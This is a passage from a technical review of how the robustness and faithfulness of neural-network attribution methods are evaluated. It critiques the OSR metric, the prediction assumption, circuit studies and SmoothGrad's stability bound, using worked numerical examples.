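| CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays (COVID-19, pneumonia or normal) | 94.5% | 76.5% |

The list of eight attribution methods includes six familiar ones: gradient saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The seventh, deconvolution, passes a class's signal backwards through the network and discards negative values on the way. The eighth, GreedyAS, searches for features that do well on an older metric, Robustness-Sᵣ. This metric measures how small a change can make the network misclassify the input when changing only a chosen set of features. GreedyAS and Robustness-Sᵣ were too slow for the X-rays.

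For each dataset, OSR ranked the explanation methods in the same order on the well-trained and badly trained networks, but the sensitivity metric of Bhatt and colleagues ranked them differently. On MNIST, it placed SmoothGrad second to gradient saliency for the well-trained network and first for the badly trained one. Integrated gradients moved from last place to fourth on CIFAR10, and guided backpropagation fell from third to last on the X-rays. Robustness-Sᵣ was much lower for well-trained networks than for badly trained ones. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that the older metrics partly measure the network, while OSR evaluates the explanation method more objectively.

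OSR differs from the sensitivity metric in both its output condition and the images it compares. OSR uses generated variants of one image, whereas the sensitivity metric uses other training images with the same predicted label. Two different photographs usually have at least one pixel that differs greatly, so a maximum-norm radius wide enough to include any neighbours may include quite different pictures. A badly trained network also gives many training images different labels, which changes the set of neighbours. OSR's steadier ranking may therefore come mostly from using variants of one image rather than from the output condition. A fairer control would be to make noisy copies of each image, discard those that change class, and check whether this simpler test also keeps the ranking the same.

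### Why did the ranking stay the same?

OSR's two rankings matched on all three datasets, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because even seven methods can be ranked in 5,040 ways. The match could reflect real differences in how robust the methods are, but it could also have less interesting causes.

One factor is the size of the scores, because OSR uses raw Euclidean distances and Kiourti and colleagues describe no step that puts the methods on a common scale. Suppose method A changes its scores for two features from (10, 5) to (10.5, 5), and method B changes its scores from (0.02, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.02).

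| Method | Same top feature? | Raw distance | Distance after scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| B | no | 0.014 | 0.63 |

On raw distance, B looks 35 times as robust as A, even though it reverses the order of the features. If one method's formula always produces smaller scores than another's, that method could rank as more robust on both a good network and a bad one. Bhatt and colleagues scaled explanations to length 1 before combining them. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) warned that comparing methods on different scales could be unfair.

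Scale probably doesn't explain the whole ranking. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, gradient times input never gives a pixel a larger score than the plain gradient, so it should do better on raw distance. Kiourti and colleagues still count both it and integrated gradients among the less robust methods. Repeating the experiment with scaled explanations would show how much of the ranking depends on scale.

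The networks in each pair also share a design, a dataset and training settings, and differ only in how long they trained. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, found that rankings of attribution methods barely change under such conditions, even with a different kind of test, which removes pixels in order of their scores and records how fast accuracy falls. They ranked eight methods on a network for aerial photographs after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the training data, and the last three rankings were almost identical. When they compared different networks on the same data, only 2 of 18 pairs of rankings had a correlation above 0.8, and 5 of 18 did when they compared the same network design on different datasets.

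A stable ranking across two stages of training is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and different network designs would be a harder test. But the earliest stage that Duan and colleagues tested came after 50 passes through the training data, while the badly trained networks of Kiourti and colleagues had only one or two. The sensitivity metric also failed on these pairs, so their similarity doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

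### Should the ranking stay the same?

A good robustness test shouldn't always rank methods in the same order. The table gives two models with different correct orders. In each row, the neighbour has exactly the same output as the original input, so the pair would pass any limit on the difference between their logits.

| Model | Input (a, b) | Neighbour (a, b) | Change in gradient saliency | Change in gradient times input |
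|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + b | (1, 1) | (0.99, 1.03) | 0 | 0.042 |
| a + 50b² | (1, 0) | (0.98, 0.02) | 2 | 0.045 |

Gradient saliency is the more robust method on the first model, and gradient times input is the more robust on the second. A metric that ranked the methods the same way on both models would be wrong about one of them. OSR, applied to these pairs, would correctly reverse the order, so it depends on the model.

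The model also affects the score of a single method. If the second model were a + 5b², moving to a neighbour at b = 0.02 with the same output would change the gradient by 0.2 instead of 2. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the model's curvature, which the output condition doesn't control. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) tries to make gradient explanations more robust by reducing the network's curvature. For image classifiers built on softmax attention, it finds that robustness depends on how widely the network spreads its attention.

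Even when the ranking stays the same, the model can have a large influence. Elangovan and Ting compared each chest X-ray network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, the last stage of training. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. To measure overlap, they divided the area highlighted in both heatmaps by the area highlighted in at least one.

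| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.009 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.134 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.136 |

LayerCAM ranks above Grad-CAM++ for every network, but the gap between them is 15 times as large for ResNet50V2 as for DenseNet201. The test changes the network's weights, not the image, so it measures a different property from OSR, but an unchanged ranking can hide differences this large in either test.

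No study seems to have tested OSR since its release, but *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) used a tighter output condition on models that detect attacks in network traffic from household and industrial devices. An altered record had to keep its predicted class, and the model's confidence that the record was an attack could change by at most 5 percentage points. Confidence could therefore fall from 99 percent to 94 percent, whereas OSR with a δ of 5 would allow it to fall to just over 50 percent.

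Tolay used a version of SHAP designed for trees to explain three kinds of tree-based model. Random forests had the most stable explanations overall. A single decision tree also kept its top features and their order. With XGBoost, which adds up many small trees, the overall ranking and direction of the scores stayed largely stable, but the top features changed more often and the sizes of the scores shifted more. The method and the output condition were the same for all three, so a tight output condition doesn't remove the model's influence. Tolay also measured top features, ranking, direction and size separately, which reveals differences that a single raw distance would mix together.

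A stable ranking can also be wrong. Designers of psychological tests distinguish reliability (getting consistent results) from validity (measuring the intended thing). *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies this distinction to tests of heatmaps and treats reliability as necessary for validity. Reliability isn't sufficient, because a metric that ranked attribution methods alphabetically would give the same order for every network. The match between the rankings for good and bad networks is evidence that OSR is reliable under those conditions. Testing its validity would require the true heatmaps, which nobody has, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) points out.

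Both papers also use a stricter reliability check that would suit OSR. They rank the attribution methods separately on each image and measure how well the rankings agree. Applied to OSR, this check would show whether its ranking holds for individual images or only on average.

### Was OSR the first of its kind?

In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues combined an output condition with neighbours from a dataset, and in 2022 Agarwal and colleagues combined one with random noise. Kiourti and colleagues cite both papers, yet write that they are the first to define robustness by what the model identifies as similar, instead of relying on adversarial attacks. They don't test OSR against the scores of Agarwal and colleagues.

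Yang and Kim had used an even stricter output condition in 2019. They looked for what they called functionally similar inputs, which give nearly the same logits for all classes, not just the predicted one. Starting with a scene, they pasted in a picture of a dog and adjusted the dog's pixels to minimise

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ − η‖δ‖₂ + R

Here f gives all the logits, δ is the added patch of pixels (in OSR, δ is a limit), η is a small weight, and R keeps the patch natural-looking and in its place. The first term keeps the output steady, and the second prevents the patch from disappearing. In one example, the logit vector had a length of 31.9 and moved by a distance of 0.2, although the dog was still plainly visible.

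Yang and Kim then checked whether the average score in that part of the image changed by more than 10 percent when they added the dog. For most of the methods they tested, the score rose by much more than that in over 80 percent of images. The exceptions were gradient saliency and Grad-CAM, which builds its heatmap from a late layer of the network. The test doesn't require the two images to look alike, so it measures something different from OSR, but Yang and Kim had already defined similarity by the network's outputs.

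OSR makes three specific additions to earlier work. It replaces the same-label rule with a margin on the logit, which could be set much stricter than the value of 5 used in the examples. Its generator produces many neighbours for one image without favouring or targeting any attribution method. Kiourti and colleagues also check the metric itself by repeating the evaluation on good and bad versions of a network, a useful test that earlier papers on output conditions had not made central to their experiments.

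## Does a similar prediction mean similar reasoning?

An attribution method may explain two inputs differently even though they count as similar under OSR, the metric of Kiourti and colleagues. The method is at fault only if the network processed both inputs in much the same way. Tests that control only the inputs and outputs, including OSR, don't check whether it did.

### Two claims in one assumption

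Such tests rely on the prediction assumption of Jacovi and Goldberg, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The phrase "if and only if" combines two claims about similar inputs:

- If the model's reasoning is similar, its decisions are similar.
- If the model's decisions are similar, its reasoning is similar.

If similar reasoning leads to similar decisions, then different decisions are a sign of different reasoning, and a tester is right to discard pairs with different outputs. This is fairly safe, because the decision is the last step of the reasoning, although a trivial difference can still change the label of an input near a class boundary. Penalising a method for its explanations of the remaining pairs requires the inference in the other direction, from similar decisions to similar reasoning. The argument goes as follows:

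1. Two inputs are similar, and so are the model's outputs.
2. Similar outputs on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, so the model reasoned similarly both times.
3. A faithful method gives similar explanations of similar reasoning.
4. The method's two explanations differ.
5. The method is therefore unfaithful on at least one of the inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg state the conclusion as a corollary of their assumption, but they don't argue that the assumption is true. They present it as one of three assumptions that underlie other researchers' tests, and leave judging its merit to future work. They also describe the similar-input principle of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola as a direct consequence of this assumption. But the principle follows only if the model also gives similar outputs whenever its inputs are similar, because the original formulas compare explanations even if the outputs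 differ.

In their view, the assumption is better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it. A disproof takes only a few suitable cases, while a proof would require checking a very large number of inputs, or even all of them. But a disproof fails if the model's reasoning changed between the two inputs tested, and a search for counterexamples tends to find such pairs. Suppose a model gives the same output for 1,000 neighbours of an input but reasons differently about ten of them. A method that describes the model perfectly will change its explanation for those ten. A search for the largest change in explanation will return one of them, and the tester will wrongly call the method unfaithful, even though the assumption holds for 99 percent of the neighbours.

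Jacovi and Goldberg criticise the habit of disproving explanations with counterexamples for another reason. An explanation is an approximation that leaves information out, so they expect every method to fail on some inputs and consider it unproductive to keep showing this. They assume that each counterexample reveals a real error in the explanation, but in the case of the 1,000 neighbours the explanation has no such error.

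### The larger of two features

A model can give similar inputs the same prediction for different reasons. Suppose it outputs the larger of two features, f = max(a, b). At a = 1.00 and b = 0.99, the output is 1.00 and comes from a. At a = 0.99 and b = 1.00, the output is also 1.00 but comes from b. The inputs are only 0.014 apart and the outputs are identical, so the pair passes any condition on how similar the outputs must be, however strict.

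The table shows four explanations of each output, using a baseline of zero for methods that need one. The last column gives the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input.

| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Integrated gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) | 100 |
| Occlusion | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 1 |
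| Shapley value | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 |

The gradient switches completely from one feature to the other, and it is correct at both inputs because a slight change to the smaller feature has no effect on the output. Occlusion and the Shapley value change much less because they measure the effect of removing a feature. If a is removed at the first input, b determines the output, which falls by only 0.01. By the ratio, these two methods look a hundred times as stable as the other two, although none of the four misdescribes the model. A test based on the top feature would fail all four, since each ranks a first at one input and b first at the other.

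Whether this example contradicts the assumption depends on what counts as reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves ask what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two of them. If the reasoning is the rule "output the larger feature", it is the same at both inputs and the assumption holds here. But attribution scores can't express such a rule. They can only show how much each feature contributed, and that did change.

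Such switches may be rare among ordinary inputs. If inputs are spread evenly over the square from 0 to 1, only about 3 percent lie within 0.01 of the line a = b, where the deciding feature changes. For the other 97 percent, the gradient is the same at every neighbour within that distance. But a deep ReLU network has far more boundaries where the gradient changes, and an attack on the explanation is designed to find them.

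### How little an output pins down

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which a classifier reduces to far fewer scores. To a first approximation, holding one logit fixed still lets the image change in 150,527 independent directions. Holding all 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier fixed leaves at least 149,528. The network's reasoning may stay the same when the image changes in these directions, but the outputs alone don't show whether it does.

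A matching label is even weaker evidence of similar reasoning. Ju and colleagues point out that a classifier with two classes would give the same label half the time even if its reasoning were random. With 1,000 equally likely classes, the chance would be one in 1,000, but a search that tries many thousands of altered inputs would still find matches.

Researchers also learn little about how different networks reason by comparing their outputs. Alongside the prediction assumption, Jacovi and Goldberg list the model assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. All 30 had learned to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and they were always right.

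He and colleagues looked for the units that carried the answer by replacing the activations of a group of units with those from another sequence and checking whether the output then followed the other sequence. The smallest group for which this worked more than 90 percent of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The researchers also prove that for every recurrent network and any chosen delay between input and output, some network without recurrence behaves identically. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay therefore cannot distinguish the two, however many are run.

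These results refute the model assumption by showing that two networks can produce identical outputs through different computations. However, robustness tests compare one network's behaviour on two inputs, and the results don't show that a single network often switches from one computation to another.

### A model that shows which words it used

Ju and colleagues looked for such switches within one model, which they built in two parts. An extractor selects some of the words in a text, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. The extractor passes on the words themselves, not its activations, so anyone can see what information reached the classifier. They couldn't use an attribution method to detect the switches, because the reliability of those methods was the point in dispute.

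They trained one version on the film reviews of SST-2 and another on MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The extractor selected about 20 percent of the words for SST-2 and 40 percent for MNLI. Accuracy was 85.6 percent on SST-2 and about 66 percent on MNLI.

They then adapted TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms until the model's label changes. Their version kept the label the same and searched for the paraphrase whose selected words overlapped least with the original selection. They measured the overlap with an F1 score, which is 1 if the selections are the same and 0 if they share no words, counting a word and its synonym as a match.

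| Dataset | Overlap, 10% of words changed | Overlap, 20% of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| MNLI, other genres | 0.52 | 0.43 |

For 31.8 percent of the SST-2 sentences, changing a tenth of the words was enough to produce a selection with no words in common with the original. Changing a fifth raised the share to 50.5 percent. (The paper also prints these shares, rounded to 0.32 and 0.51, in a table that it mislabels as similarity scores.)

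When the search could change a fifth of the words, it found paraphrases that kept the same label, but the words the extractor selected overlapped with its original selection less than a random selection would. In a sentence of 19 words, a typical length for SST-2, the extractor selects about four. Two random selections of four words would have an average overlap of 0.21 and would share no words about 35 percent of the time.

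The experiment shows that a shared label and a similar meaning don't guarantee similar reasoning, but it can't show how often reasoning changes. The search looked for the worst case, and Ju and colleagues give no figures for ordinary paraphrases. The model is also unusual because its classifier receives only the words the extractor selects, so a slight change in the extractor's scores can replace one word with another. A standard classifier might shift only a little weight between the two words.

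The search held only the label fixed, not the score, so the results don't apply directly to criteria that tightly limit the output. Selecting different words also doesn't necessarily mean the model reasoned differently, because the extractor reads the whole text and could in effect choose a label itself, then pass on any words that signal it. Ju and colleagues note that the model can also reason differently about the same selected words.

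### Changes inside the network

In a visual example, Agarwal and colleagues trained a network with a hidden layer of 100 units on the circles dataset, in which the points of one class surround those of the other. They then made slightly altered copies of one point, all of which the network put in the same class as the original. The hidden-layer activations for some copies were far from the original's and resembled those for points of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as the network taking different "logic paths" to the same label.

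The example is weaker evidence against a strict output condition. The network computes its logits directly from the hidden layer, so if a copy's activations resemble those of the other class, its logits probably do too. The copy may have kept its label only narrowly, in which case a tight tolerance on the logits would have excluded it.

Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, tested a spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses, that recognises 35 spoken commands. The network receives each recording as a table of counts in 5-millisecond steps. Dikmen changed the input by moving a single count to the step before or after, and tested all 725,070 possible moves for 100 recordings instead of searching for the worst one. The predicted class stayed the same in 699,250 cases, but the output of the network's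 last block changed in 617,941 (88 percent) of those.

Even a tiny change counted towards the 88 percent, but most changes were large. When the class stayed the same, the median change was 65 percent of the length of the original activation vector, only slightly below the 70 percent for moves that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A tighter limit on how much the output could change might not have helped much, because among moves that altered the last block but not the class, the size of the internal change had a median rank correlation of 0.06 with the change in the correct class's margin over its strongest rival.

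A large change in activations doesn't necessarily mean a change in reasoning. If a pulse arrives one step later, the activations differ, but later layers may treat both versions alike. Spiking networks may also be an extreme case, since each unit either fires or doesn't.

Raw distances between a language model's activations can be misleading. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, varied the wording, format, context and language of 4,411 factual and mathematical questions. They ran 16 models on the resulting 76,766 queries and recorded each model's internal state just before it answered. Between 93 and 96 percent of the squared shift away from the original question's state was common to all questions. Much of what looks like a change in how a model handles one question may therefore be a general effect of something like switching to another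 language.

Shi and colleagues removed this common shift and compared the remaining shift with the typical distance between two different questions of the same kind. For factual questions, the models' average stability scores correspond to a remaining shift of about 0.6 to 2.3 times that distance. Stability varied widely even among questions that a model had originally answered correctly. When they tested Qwen2.5-7B on new versions of these questions, it answered 83.8 percent of the more stable ones correctly but only 66.3 percent of the less stable ones.

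They also ran an experiment that partly supports the prediction assumption. They replaced a model's internal state for a reworded question with its state for the original. In the last quarter of the layers, this produced the right answer in 87 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent when the state came from a different question. The states for two versions of a question therefore seem largely interchangeable near the output. But between 40 and 50 percent of the way through the network, the figures were 38 and 36 percent, so the experiment gives little evidence that the earlier steps were the same.

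### Circuits in language models

Studies of circuits trace those earlier steps more directly. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that reproduces most of the network's performance on a task when researchers disable the rest. In a language model, the components are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word.

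In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. The prompts resembled "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the opening pair.

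The same attention head copies the right name to the output in both groups, but it receives very different signals. When the name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues used a language model to write and grade these descriptions of the signals, so they call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

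Swapping two names changes the input more than most robustness tests do. In another model, Pythia-160M, the circuits differed mainly with the surface wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then". Such wording changes are similar to the synonym swaps in robustness tests for text.

A model's internal state can also change without its output changing, and vice versa. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports how Llama-3.2-3B responded to five phrasings of a counting task whose correct answer was 10. The table lists three of the phrasings, with the number that the researchers read from the model's internal state at the input to one of the last layers.

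| Phrasing | State entering the late layer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "how many" | 10 | 10 |
| "tally" | 8 | 10 |
| original | 10 | 14 |

The model gave the same answer to the "how many" and "tally" phrasings, although its states differed. It gave different answers to the original phrasing and "how many", even though its state looked the same for both. An output filter would therefore keep the first pair and discard the second. Five phrasings are too few to show how common such mismatches are, and a single digit is a crude summary of the state.

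Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared circuits on a larger scale in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They made several variants of each of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the rule for the correct answer. They then found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a failure only if performance dropped by more than chance variation could explain. The table shows the results for 136 pairs of variants across three models.

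| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient, as in the prompts above | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. If just one circuit transfers, one variant's mechanism may include the other's. The continued sequences show that changes in form don't always change the circuit.

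The circuits also differed more as the inputs grew further apart. In the task with boxes, Qwen2.5-7B's circuits for questions about neighbouring positions in the list shared 60 to 76 percent of their combined connections, while those for the first and eighth positions shared 41 percent. A circuit found for the first position reproduced 93 percent of the model's performance there but 27 percent at the eighth. This fits the prediction assumption, which applies only to similar inputs.

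Studies of closer paraphrases find partial overlap. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared the circuits for different phrasings of one question and a circuit for the task as a whole. When each circuit was limited to 500 connections, they all had 66 in common. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when researchers reworded prompts asking a model to rate sentences, the original and new circuits always shared more than 45 percent of their combined components, although the connections between components changed.

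Shared components are weak evidence of shared reasoning. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined six tasks and five models and found that the models use mostly the same components even for unrelated tasks. Disabling one task's circuit reduced accuracy on a second task about as much as disabling the second task's own circuit. Circuits made up of individual neurons were more specific to each task, but much less consistent from one example of a task to the next. So whether two examples appear to share a mechanism depends on the level of detail at which the circuits are examined.

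Different circuits don't prove different reasoning either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a model completes the second copy of a repeated sequence of words. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, and the connections in these circuits differed between common and rare words. The models seemed to have a separate mechanism for each.

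But the connections that seemed specific to rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 percent of their performance. The models' internal states were also interchangeable between common and rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues got different circuits even when they repeated the extraction with equally common words. They conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent sets of connections, and call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

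To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests correctly found separate mechanisms in these networks. In the Pythia models, the tests could have missed small effects, and they didn't measure differences between features inside a component.

This finding weakens any argument based only on circuits having different connections. It weakens Rai and colleagues' argument less, because they tested whether each circuit worked on the other variant. But a circuit may fail that test because the search dropped a connection that the full model uses for both variants.

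### Where the assumption is more credible

Robustness alone does not ensure that a model behaves in the same way on similar inputs. Agarwal and colleagues allow that a smooth or robust model may do so, and Ju and colleagues also recommend testing attribution methods on more robust models. But the model max(a, b) is very robust, since its output never changes by more than the largest change in a feature, and its gradient still flips from one feature to the other when b overtakes a.

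Smoothness does help. A rounded version of the same model is

f = (1/β) log(e^(βa) + e^(βb))

where a higher β makes the corner sharper. By symmetry, the output is the same at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) for every β, but the gradient behaves very differently:

| β | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 5 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 46 |
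| 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 100 |

When β is 10, the model uses both features almost equally at both inputs, so the assumption is nearly true for this pair. If an attribution method gave very different explanations for the two inputs, the tester would have good reason to blame the method. When β is 1,000, the same difference would not be evidence against the method, and the tester can't tell from the outputs which case applies.

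Ju and colleagues also expect reasoning to be more stable when predictions are confident. They cite earlier work suggesting that a model's reasoning becomes more random as its uncertainty increases, and propose leaving out predictions with low confidence. This would exclude inputs that only narrowly keep their label, but a confident model can still switch from one deciding feature to another. For example, if the logit of one class is 10 × max(a, b) and the logit of the only other class is 0, the model is more than 99.99 percent confident at both inputs, and the deciding feature still changes.

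A wide margin between classes can hide differences in reasoning. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. Different sets of connections can produce nearly the same final scores, and the margin prevents the small differences in score from changing the prediction. The theorem is about alternative circuits for one task, not the computations a model actually performs on two inputs, but in both cases a wider margin allows larger differences in score without changing the prediction.

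A tighter limit on the difference in outputs excludes more of the misleading pairs, especially if it applies to every output instead of one. Suppose the model that outputs the larger feature also has a second output equal to a. The second output falls from 1.00 to 0.99 between the two inputs, so a limit of 0.005 on both outputs would exclude the pair. This works only if some output changes enough when the model switches from one feature to the other. Dombrowski and colleagues altered images to produce almost any heatmap they chose while the full vector of outputs barely changed, so two inputs to a real network can pass even this stricter test and still have very different gradients.

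A switch is also less likely when the inputs are closer together, as Rai and colleagues found for neighbouring positions. But a switch can still happen at any distance, however small. Between (1.0000, 0.9999) and (0.9999, 1.0000), the gradient of max(a, b) still flips completely, and the ratio rises from 100 to 10,000.

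## Is a more robust explanation a more faithful one?

A method can pass every robustness test without using the model. For example, it could score each pixel by how close it is to the centre of the image. Every image would then get the same heatmap, so the distance between any two explanations would be zero, and the top pixels and their ranking would never change. Adding output conditions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the explanations would still be identical. The heatmaps might look convincing, since photographers often put their subject in the middle of the frame.

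Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, note that a constant explanation like this gets the best possible sensitivity score. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020), which introduced the GreedyAS method, makes the same point and advises against using sensitivity alone.

An explanation can be the same for every input and still be correct, like the gradient of 3a + b. The centre-of-the-image method is flawed because its scores would be the same for any model.

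### How noise buys robustness

SmoothGrad can approach a constant explanation by degrees. The larger the standard deviation σ of its noise, the wider the area over which it averages gradients. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, derived a limit on how fast the average can change. If no gradient of the model is longer than G, the limit they print is

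‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ (G / 2σ) × ‖x − x′‖

The proof compares the clouds of noisy copies around the two inputs:

1. Where the clouds overlap, they contain the same points with the same gradients, so this part of the two averages cancels out.
2. By a standard inequality, the share of each cloud outside the overlap is at most ‖x − x′‖ / 2σ.
3. Since no gradient is longer than G, the unshared part of one cloud contributes at most G × ‖x − x′‖ / 2σ to the difference.

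Each cloud has a part that the other lacks, but the published proof counts only one of these parts, so the limit should be G/σ, twice the printed value. The model that outputs the larger of a and b confirms this. Its gradient is always (1, 0) or (0, 1), so G is 1. Between (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), the plain gradient changes 100 times as much as the input. The table shows SmoothGrad's results at two noise levels.

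| σ | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | Actual ratio | Printed limit | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) | 52 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 5.6 | 5 | 10 |

The actual ratio exceeds the printed limit in both rows. With either constant, multiplying the noise by ten divides the limit by ten, and the formula does not depend on how sharply the model bends or how often it switches between features.

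Further from the switch, SmoothGrad makes the explanation less faithful. At a = 1.0 and b = 0.8, the output doesn't respond to b until b rises by more than 0.2. With σ = 1, SmoothGrad still gives b a score of 0.44, against 0.56 for a. As σ grows, both scores approach 0.5 at every input, and the explanation becomes constant.

For some models, adding noise doesn't change the explanation. The gradient of a + 50b² is (1, 100b), which has no maximum length, so the theorem doesn't apply. Noise above and below b averages out, so SmoothGrad still returns (1, 100b) however large σ is.

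The limit also applies to an average over infinitely many copies, while a real run uses a finite sample. In tests on networks that predict bankruptcies and online purchases, Agarwal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's scores were nearly as stable as they would get with about 200 copies. They also proved that a simplified LIME gives the same scores as SmoothGrad on average. This version fits an unweighted linear model to normally distributed copies and doesn't sort features into bins. The same limit applies to its average scores, so any further instability must come from the sampling.

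### Small changes and large ones

Whether smoothing makes an explanation less faithful depends on which behaviour of the model the explanation should match. Yeh and colleagues ask how well the scores predict the effect of substantial changes, such as removing part of an image. If r is the amount subtracted from the input, their measure is

infidelity = average over r of [ r·E(x) − (f(x) − f(x − r)) ]²

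The first term is the drop in output that the explanation predicts, and the rest is the actual drop. The next table applies this formula to the function max(a, b) at (a, b) = (1.00, 0.99), with σ = 0.1 for SmoothGrad.

| Change | Actual drop | Drop predicted by the gradient | Drop predicted by SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a by 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Lower b by 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
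| Lower a by 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0026 |
| Lower b by 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.0024 |

For the two large changes, SmoothGrad's average squared error is half the gradient's (0.06 against 0.12). For the two small changes, the gradient has no error, but SmoothGrad does. Smoothing has made this explanation more robust, more faithful to large changes, and less faithful to small ones.

Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of the favourable result. The infidelity of a smoothed explanation is at most C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) times the average infidelity of the explanations it combines. C₁ is small if the model's response to removals varies much less between neighbours than the explanation does. C₂ is small if the neighbours' errors cancel out. With C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.5, smoothing would leave at most 63 percent of the average infidelity. Yeh and colleagues allow C₁ to be as high as 0.71, but the formula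 gives no usable bound from 0.25 upwards, where the denominator is zero or negative.

They then measured both properties on images. Square in the table is their own method. It computes the scores that minimise infidelity when random squares of the image are removed, and the test also removes squares. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | MNIST, sensitivity | MNIST, infidelity | ImageNet, sensitivity | ImageNet, infidelity |
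|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.26 | 1.72 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Square | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Smoothing lowered both sensitivity and infidelity, though it barely affected infidelity on ImageNet. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the right amount of smoothing can avoid a trade-off between the two. But sensitivity is a poor guide to which method is most faithful. Square had the lowest infidelity on both datasets, yet was the most robust method on MNIST and the least robust on ImageNet.

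A small experiment with people had a similar result. Yeh and colleagues trained one model to recognise birds and frogs from the picture alone and another to rely on a caption beside it. Sixteen people saw explanations and had to work out which half of the image the model used. They were right 47 percent of the time with plain gradients and 50 percent with SmoothGrad, which is the rate expected from guessing. There were 32 answers for each method, so SmoothGrad led to only one more correct answer than plain gradients. With the explanation that minimised infidelity, people were right 88 percent of the time.

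Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, define faithfulness mainly as a match with the gradient, which makes a conflict unavoidable. They choose the explanations that minimise a weighted sum of penalties. For just two inputs, the sum could be

‖E(x) − ∇f(x)‖² + ‖E(x′) − ∇f(x′)‖² + λ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖²

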